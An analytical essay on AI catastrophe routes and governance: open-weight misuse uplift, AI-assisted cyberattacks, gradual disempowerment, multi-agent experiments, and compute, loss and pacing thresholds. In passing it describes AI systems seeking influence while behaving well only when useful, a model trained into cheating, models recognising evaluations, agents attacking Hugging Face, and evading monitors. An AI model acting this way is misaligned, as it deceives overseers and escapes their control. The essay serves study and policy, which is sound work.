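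Before they release a model, companies are asking whether it would help an attacker more than existing models do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, with no laboratory work, that tested whether the company's new model would help a novice plan an attack more than Kimi K3, an existing model. This is a sensible way to judge the harm from one release, but not from a long series of them. If each of ten releases helped an attacker only 10% more than the one before, the last would help 2.6 times as much as the original, although no single release looked important.

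### Cyberattacks

The case that copied models are dangerous is stronger in cybersecurity, because the whole attack can take place on computers. AISI tested open-weight models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude model. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and on average neither model completed all 32 steps.

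Attackers already use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The group misused a leading model rather than a copied one, and Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company could have done either.

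Neither the tests nor this case comes close to a catastrophe that kills millions of people. That would probably require an attack on something like a power grid or a hospital system that lasted long enough to prevent repair. Better evidence about those systems would be more useful for judging catastrophic risk than another measurement of the gap between open and closed models.

### Are materials and skill the real barrier?

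Sceptics argue that a lack of information was never what stopped people from causing mass harm. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid being caught. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) partly supports this view, finding that AI already helps people a great deal with information, but that its help across the whole chain from idea to harm is low and uncertain. Hong and colleagues' trial didn't test the whole chain, because it gave participants a working laboratory and materials.

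The objection is right about how small the chance of success is, but that doesn't mean AI makes little difference to it. Roughly,

chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of managing everything else

Suppose a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of getting the necessary knowledge and a 1% chance of managing everything else, for an overall chance of 0.2%. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 80%, the overall chance quadruples to 0.8%, even though materials and skill are as hard to get as before. If the attacker already had an 80% chance of getting the knowledge, AI could raise the overall chance from 0.8% to at most 1%. So the disagreement is about how often a lack of knowledge stops people now, which the existing trials don't measure.

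Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish basic laboratory technique, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that basic technique is enough for some kinds of misuse. The low completion rates in the eight-week trial are a reason to doubt that people learn the basics that easily, although its participants had no teacher and many had poor advice.

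Forecasters take an intermediate view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. This is a judgement about something nobody has observed, but it seems reasonable that the risk would rise less than fivefold, because some outbreaks would come from accidents or trained scientists, which helping novices would have little effect on.

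### How much time would defenders have?

Pilz and colleagues argue that because large developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, they can warn everyone else and help prepare defences before it spreads. This is probably the best reason to think that copying need not lead to disaster. A company with a stronger model and more chips could search for software flaws and help fix them before attackers had a comparable model. Governments could use the time to tighten controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which work regardless of the model an attacker has.

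Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

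The hospital's problem is worse than the four-to-seven-month gap suggests, because fixing a flaw can reveal it. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built its attacks from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For those flaws, the warning came too late to help anyone waiting for the update. Defence against a disease could be slower still, and having the better model may not help. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for something a weaker model had helped create.

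The early warning also depends on a large developer's model having the capability and the developer noticing it. Specialised biological models often come from universities, and few of their developers test for dangerous uses, so there may be no warning. Even a large developer can take a while to discover what its model can do. If it finds a dangerous ability three months after release, and an open-weight model has the same ability a month after that discovery, defenders have one month to prepare.

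## Could the way society uses AI cause a catastrophe without a leap in capability?

Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe that, unlike a cyberattack or biological attack, has no culprit. In their accounts, companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and the danger grows as they hand over more. These accounts don't require any AI system to make a sudden leap in ability or try to seize power.

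### How people could lose their leverage

The fullest account of this kind is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content. If AI could fill all of those roles, institutions could neglect people and still thrive.

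People's influence over the economy comes mostly from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and say labour's share of GDP has been around 60% for over a century. Businesses produce coffee or houses because people have money to buy them, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

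People could become richer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and workers receive 60. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers would receive 100 units. They would be two-thirds richer but command a much smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If labour's share fell to 3%, workers would receive 30 units, half what they started with. Kulveit and colleagues call the extreme case absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

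A government that lived on the profits of AI might behave like governments that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Oil wealth hasn't had this effect in Norway, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Automating the police and army would be a more serious change, because machines would probably follow an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it started.

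The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its believers tended to die out along with their communities. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read, a harmful ideology could flourish without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example of culture spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out the same character in other companies' models.

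These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying, which makes it easier to replace more. The government could respond by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money just as it stopped depending on them for taxes and soldiers. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it shows how a sensible policy in one area could weaken people's position in another. But the argument rests on incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong they would be.

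### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

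A simple model shows how this could happen without any large change in AI. Suppose each failure in a network of connected systems causes m further failures on average. If m is less than 1, the expected total from a single failure is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, only the size of the network limits the total. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on the same few AI models, m might rise slowly for years with little visible effect, and then a routine fault could spread everywhere. Drawing on an older theory of industrial accidents, Chin similarly argues that small faults in complicated, tightly connected systems can combine disastrously even when each part seems to work as intended. But nobody has measured m for a modern society. Like Kasirzadeh's scenario, the model shows how a collapse could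 happen, but not how likely it is.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, things visibly go wrong long before the collapse. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions might instead perform better than ever by the usual measures, with rising output and falling crime, while people lose their influence over them. Officials who watched only for crises could miss this loss.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes earlier versions of both ideas. Christiano expects AI to be especially good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. If a police force used AI to reduce reported crime, the system could lower the figure by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whatever works. Similar distortions in business and politics could leave people with little real control even while the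 statistics look impressive. Christiano also describes a more violent scenario, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. During a war or a natural disaster, so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover.

Christiano attributes both endings to failing to align AI with what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each system did what its owner asked, because the owner is often a company or government under pressure to compete.

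### AI as an ordinary technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think the danger depends on how people use AI, but they are much less alarmed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies need time to turn it into products, and customers need time to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect people to stay in control of AI and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

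They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that AI could do serious harm without a sudden leap in capability, and that much depends on institutions. They disagree about whether people will keep a necessary role. If supervising AI remains human work, companies and governments will still need people, and gradual disempowerment will stall. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for close human supervision, so companies that insist on it will lose to those that don't. Slow adoption doesn't settle this, since replacing people over 60 years could have the same result as replacing them over ten, though it would give everyone more time to respond.

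The proposed remedies also differ. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and coordinating between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI companies and want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they recommend measures such as security testing for hospitals and power grids.

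The follow-up also weakens the case for calm. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged that society had work to do on catastrophic risks but was on track. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, which describes the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. If resilience is the main defence, governments' limited progress in building it matters a great deal.

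### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can't experiment on a whole society, but they can test whether a group of AI agents behaves worse than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

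No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least

27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500

or $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people, half of those with sepsis.

Single agents put more weight on catching sepsis than did teams of nine copies of the same model, with one managing and eight writing code. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

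Agents in teams often worked on their own part of the program without checking the whole, or noticed a problem and treated it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, and tried to measure how much of the gap between single agents and teams it explained. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so diffusion of responsibility statistically accounts for about 84% of it.

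The link was much weaker in another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models there instead of the largest, so greater capability didn't reliably make teams better or worse. A fairly easy fix, making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and giving the team a written safety specification, removed most or all of the gap in both tasks. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

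Agents that work for different people have the additional problem that nobody is in charge of all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when one agent handled every request, 30% when separate agents could message each other, and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16.

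Separate agents can work together well with the right instructions. In a test where they had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But somebody had to diagnose the problem and give every agent the same instructions. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to do this when different users' agents happen to interact.

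Similar agents can also make each other worse off by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching while the others stayed. In groups of people and agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

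Making the agents less alike can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which each of nine agents saw a different number in its instructions. With one model, Sol, this raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25, while showing all nine agents the same number lowered the average to 5.12. The different numbers also helped Gemini but had no clear effect on two other models.

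None of these failures is close to a catastrophe, and simple changes fixed many of them. Gradual disempowerment would be more dangerous because people might no longer be able to make such changes.

### Signs from the labour market

Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of income as one measure for tracking disempowerment. A fall well below the long-run 60% would fit their account but would be weak evidence by itself, because the share can also fall when profits boom, without anyone losing a job to AI.

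Other figures show little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up responds to an essay by the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is affecting the labour market slowly. He cites average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

Healthy wages wouldn't refute the theory either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. They also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, which would be harder to measure than wages but much closer to what worries them.

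### Competition between companies and states

Companies might keep people in important roles if their rivals did the same. Suppose two companies decide each year whether to have people review their AI systems' decisions. Each company earns 3 if both keep human review and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each company earns more this year by dropping human review, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

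Rivals who expect to keep competing can sometimes avoid this. Suppose each company keeps human review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. If p is the chance that the competition continues another year, a company that keeps review expects to earn 3/(1 − p) in total, and one that drops it expects 5 + p/(1 − p). Keeping review earns at least as much as dropping it when p is 0.5 or more.

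*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that cooperation of this kind should be feasible because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. But cooperation breaks down if a one-year advantage could decide the contest, or if neither side can tell what the other is doing. Human review is also easy to fake, since a company can employ someone to approve thousands of decisions a day without reading them.

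Military competition is harder to restrain, because governments keep their capabilities secret and a single defeat can be final. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to be at a disadvantage against countries that give more power to AI. Giving AI that power could make accidents more likely. Kasirzadeh mentions that a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. Automated weapons on two sides might similarly escalate a false alarm.

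Christiano worries that military leaders could give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it. Forces that obeyed every order would also be dangerous, because a government that had them would no longer need the consent of human soldiers. Better alignment would make disobedience less likely, but it would also make governments more willing to replace those soldiers.

Competition can reward caution. RAND, a US research organisation, describes national competition over AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country that adopts AI quickly but suffers repeated accidents may keep less of the benefit than a more careful rival. How far this helps probably depends on the industry. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that they think safety dynamics differ fundamentally between fields. An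 airline has a strong reason to be careful because it loses customers when its planes crash, whereas a company that slowly reduces people's influence over the economy causes no comparable event for which it would be held responsible.

### Could people change course?

A slow process gives people time to notice it and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people who feel threatened by AI will organise against it, and their resistance could slow or even reverse its spread. He borrows the idea that a technology makes new things possible but people decide whether to do them.

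This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide into disempowerment without resisting, but the resistance could go badly. Jedlička also expects AI to bring a risk of major social conflict. Resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. Workers can stop a company by striking while it needs them, but they would have little effect after it had automated their jobs. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. He also expects any country that slowed down alone to fall behind economically and militarily.

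*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could make resistance to disempowerment much more effective. For example, an honest AI adviser could warn voters that a popular policy would take away their influence. People could also own the companies that use AI, and so receive the profits even if nobody earned a wage. Bales similarly argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI would gain power in a takeover isn't enough to show that humans would lose it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the chance of all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is only a guess, from notes described as very rough.

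Property ownership is a strong objection to the idea that *everyone* would lose power, but it would do little to protect people who own almost nothing. If all human income came from property, a small group might control most of the economy while everybody else depended on its goodwill. This could be catastrophic under Chin's definition, which includes severe disruption of the social and political order. Owners might not keep their power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong position at the start.

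Aligned AI would also help only if people wanted to hear the truth. A section of the notes meant to make the best case for gradual disempowerment describes a scenario in which customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. Companies would then lose business by selling more honest systems, even if they knew exactly how to build them.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

The process may be gradual, but for people to lose nearly all their leverage, AI would eventually have to outcompete them in almost every important role, including soldier, official and supervisor of other AI systems. People could threaten to stop doing any essential work that still needed large numbers of them. If that work needed only a few technicians, those technicians might have enormous leverage and everyone else very little.

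The complete disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore still requires very capable AI, whether that comes from larger training runs or better algorithms. It doesn't require a sudden leap in capability or AI that seizes power. A collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes might need much less capable AI. Existing models can write propaganda and break into software, and companies could connect them to far more of the systems that people depend on. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people would probably keep most of their leverage over companies and governments, but the systems they depend on could keep growing more fragile for years as more organisations adopted existing models.

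## Is training compute a good measure of danger for setting limits?

Several governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. This should work fairly well if catastrophic risk comes mainly from scaling, because the most dangerous models will be those trained with the most compute. But if the risk comes mainly from other routes, some dangerous models will fall below any threshold a government is likely to choose. By mid-2026, even Anthropic, which had supported one of these thresholds, wanted a lower one.

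### What the thresholds do

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model this way because of its capabilities (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

California, New York and Illinois set their training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total as well as pretraining. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a US think tank, describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework.

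A company may exceed any of these thresholds by as much as it likes if it meets the requirements. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and there must be more now. Far fewer exceed 10^26, but outsiders can't count them reliably because companies usually keep the figures secret. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is well above both thresholds.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a big industrial project. Finishing one in 90 days takes roughly 32,000 chips if each averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. A 10^25 FLOP run would take about 3,200 over the same period.

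### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is related to capability, and therefore to risk, and that it is easy to quantify. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can partly check the estimate against the developer's chips. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small companies and universities.

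Heim and Koessler want compute to be only a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine what precautions the developer had to take. Calling compute a useful first filter is a much weaker claim than calling it a measure of danger. A filter can wrongly flag many harmless models and still be useful, as long as checking them takes little effort. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody checks it.

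### What the critics predicted

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would miss too much. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, distillation and letting a model reason for longer all improved performance with little or no extra training compute. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work, and suggested updating the threshold as the field changes and combining it with other indicators of risk.

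Caputo raised a legal problem in January 2025, when reasoning models were new. The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and he thought regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover gains from reasoning. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold however long it reasons about a question. Caputo also worried that regulators were relying on having only a few large companies to watch. If scaling up pretraining stopped producing worthwhile gains, many more companies might be able to build leading models.

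Hooker's argument has held up well. Caputo was right that reasoning would produce large gains, but he took seriously reports that pretraining was stalling, and OpenAI's loss data show it improving quickly again in 2026. The leading models still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, although others now catch up within months. Training compute therefore still works as a filter for identifying the right companies, but it works less well for identifying the right models.

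The best evidence that a compute threshold can miss advanced models comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but this is hard to check without OpenAI's compute figures.

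The claim about Claude covers most models but not the largest, so Mythos and Fable may have exceeded 10^26, as one reader points out in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't omit compute from a later stage of training. If models this good can come from runs this small, an international agreement that monitors only the largest clusters would miss more and more of the places where someone could train one.

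### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks that is far too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says it is about 100 times below the compute used for the leading models and expects smaller developers to bear the costs.

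They disagree partly because they want the threshold to do different things. The 10^26 line first appeared in a US executive order in October 2023, since revoked. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, as in Alexander's figures, a threshold meant to catch the same capability three years later would have to fall to

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

But if the threshold is meant to catch only the very largest runs, it should rise with them. At 4.3-fold growth a year, it would now be

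10^26 × 4.3^3 ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP

The second figure is more than 2,000 times the first. The falling threshold makes more sense for biological weapons, because the capability an attacker needs stays about the same whatever the leading companies are doing. The rising one is more reasonable for the risk of losing control of the most advanced systems, though that depends on companies continuing to need more compute to advance.

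24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies as compute gets cheaper. At the prices in a comment on Byrnes's essay, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2025 and would cost about $1 million in 2030. Limiting the rule to companies above a certain level of revenue or spending would largely solve this, but it would also exempt a small company that had copied a dangerous model.

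The draft uses compute only to decide which models to cover. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed, and it relies on tests for the hard part, which is determining what a model could do.

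### Limiting loss instead

In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss slowing their own progress, which they call pacing. In November Pachocki proposed that the companies adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the programs that check a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour.

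Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's code falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to say where a limit should go, although a company worried about unknown capabilities might reasonably stop early for the same reason.

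Better algorithms don't help a developer get around a limit on loss, but Kaplan replied in December that reinforcement learning does. A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two by his measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan describing loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

Kaplan also warns that companies would respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). I think this is the most serious objection, given how Hacker-Opus turned out. A rule based on the scaling account could make the danger from flawed training worse. How much worse is uncertain, because companies already have every reason to use as much reinforcement learning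 as they can.

Companies could also game loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. The trick would be harder to spot if a company made its model give just one token in 200 a probability of a billionth. That would still raise the average loss by about 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.68 look worse than one at 0.76. Auditors could look for this in the training code, or retrain the model briefly to see whether the loss falls. Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to game than most of the alternatives.

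Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, worry more about what happens when the limit ends. While it was in force, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and companies would keep buying chips. By Alexander's figures, a company that had waited a year could increase effective compute about 10.7-fold in its next run, and a thief who stole the unused algorithms could achieve a similar increase. Almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem.

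Larsen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a loss limit enforced by a reasonable third party would be good, though less good than other options. They think a shared test set would make it fairly easy to compare companies' losses. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit alone would come too late.

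### Limiting AI research

The alternatives that the AI Futures Project prefers apply to research as well as to finished models. One is a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities, including experiments. Such a cap needs a definition of capabilities work that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting a safety project does less harm than exempting a capabilities project. It also treats work that uses little compute as negligible. This makes sense if progress depends on large experiments, but it would exempt the kind of low-compute discovery that Byrnes expects.

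Another option is a deployment lag, which would require a company to wait for a set period before using a new model for AI research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a version of this. The lag would slow the loop in which AI improves AI, but the company could still test and sell the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. Current models are far more informative, and progress has sped up. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with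 authoritarian governments. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five elements. Three would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit, meant to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Faisal reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. As Amodei acknowledges, coordinated pacing would let the leading companies keep their commercial advantage, so rivals have some reason to be suspicious. But embedded evaluators would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on pacing do not name anyone to make these checks.

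A California bill introduced in December 2026 combines several of these ideas. It would cap the share of compute that a company can use for advanced AI research and impose a deployment lag, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending condition addresses most of Sacks's complaint, and the limits themselves don't depend on the size of any one training run.

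An agreement between countries also has to deal with growth in chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so after two years each country has 16 times the chips and four times the research capacity. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.7. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, monitoring well enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. This suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited the growth of chips.

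### Four measures compared

Compute is the only main measure that a government can use before training starts. Loss can be measured during pretraining and reflects improvements in algorithms. Capability tests come later still, but they measure something much closer to the danger. They can capture gains from reinforcement learning and extra inference compute if the testers give the model enough time and the right tools.

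According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures. One is a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other two are how easily a model can get past the systems that monitor it and how far AI has sped up AI research. Because any single score averages many abilities, a model could be unusually good at designing pathogens without scoring unusually high overall. Tests are also getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and models like Astra often recognise when somebody is testing them.

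AI's contribution to AI research is the most direct measure of whether a software intelligence explosion has begun, but the hardest to obtain. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate it, and people still disagree about the result. A company could report that AI writes 90% of its code, but that figure would say little about AI's contribution if human judgement or experiments were limiting the pace of research. A legal limit based on deployment lag is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check which model the researchers were using and when.

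The measures differ most in which of the six routes to catastrophe they would detect.

| Source of danger | Training compute | Loss | Capability tests | AI's share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Warns before training | Warns during pretraining | Warn after training | Little use |
| AI that improves AI | Misses gains from software | Shows gains in pretraining | Warn, but perhaps briefly | Best early warning |
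| A new kind of algorithm | Misses it | May not apply | Warn only if someone tests the system | Misses a human discovery |
| Flawed training | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it unless they also test behaviour | Misses it |
| Small or copied models | Misses the copy | Misses the copy | Warn if testers check the original model first | Little use |
| Society's use of AI | Misses it | Misses it | Show what AI could replace, not what it has replaced | Covers one industry |

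Flawed training is the clearest case where the usual measures fail. Hacker-Opus had the same pretraining, and therefore the same pretraining loss, as the model it started from, so a compute threshold would hardly have distinguished the two. A regulator would have to inspect the training environments or test how the model behaves when it could gain by cheating. Embedded evaluators could inspect the environments, which is a good argument for having them even if nobody agrees on a limit.

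Testing the leading models is more useful than testing copies of them, because it can give defenders warning before the copies exist. A compute threshold helps here only by identifying which models to test first. It would miss small specialised biological models, so regulators would have to identify those by the data they use or their purpose.

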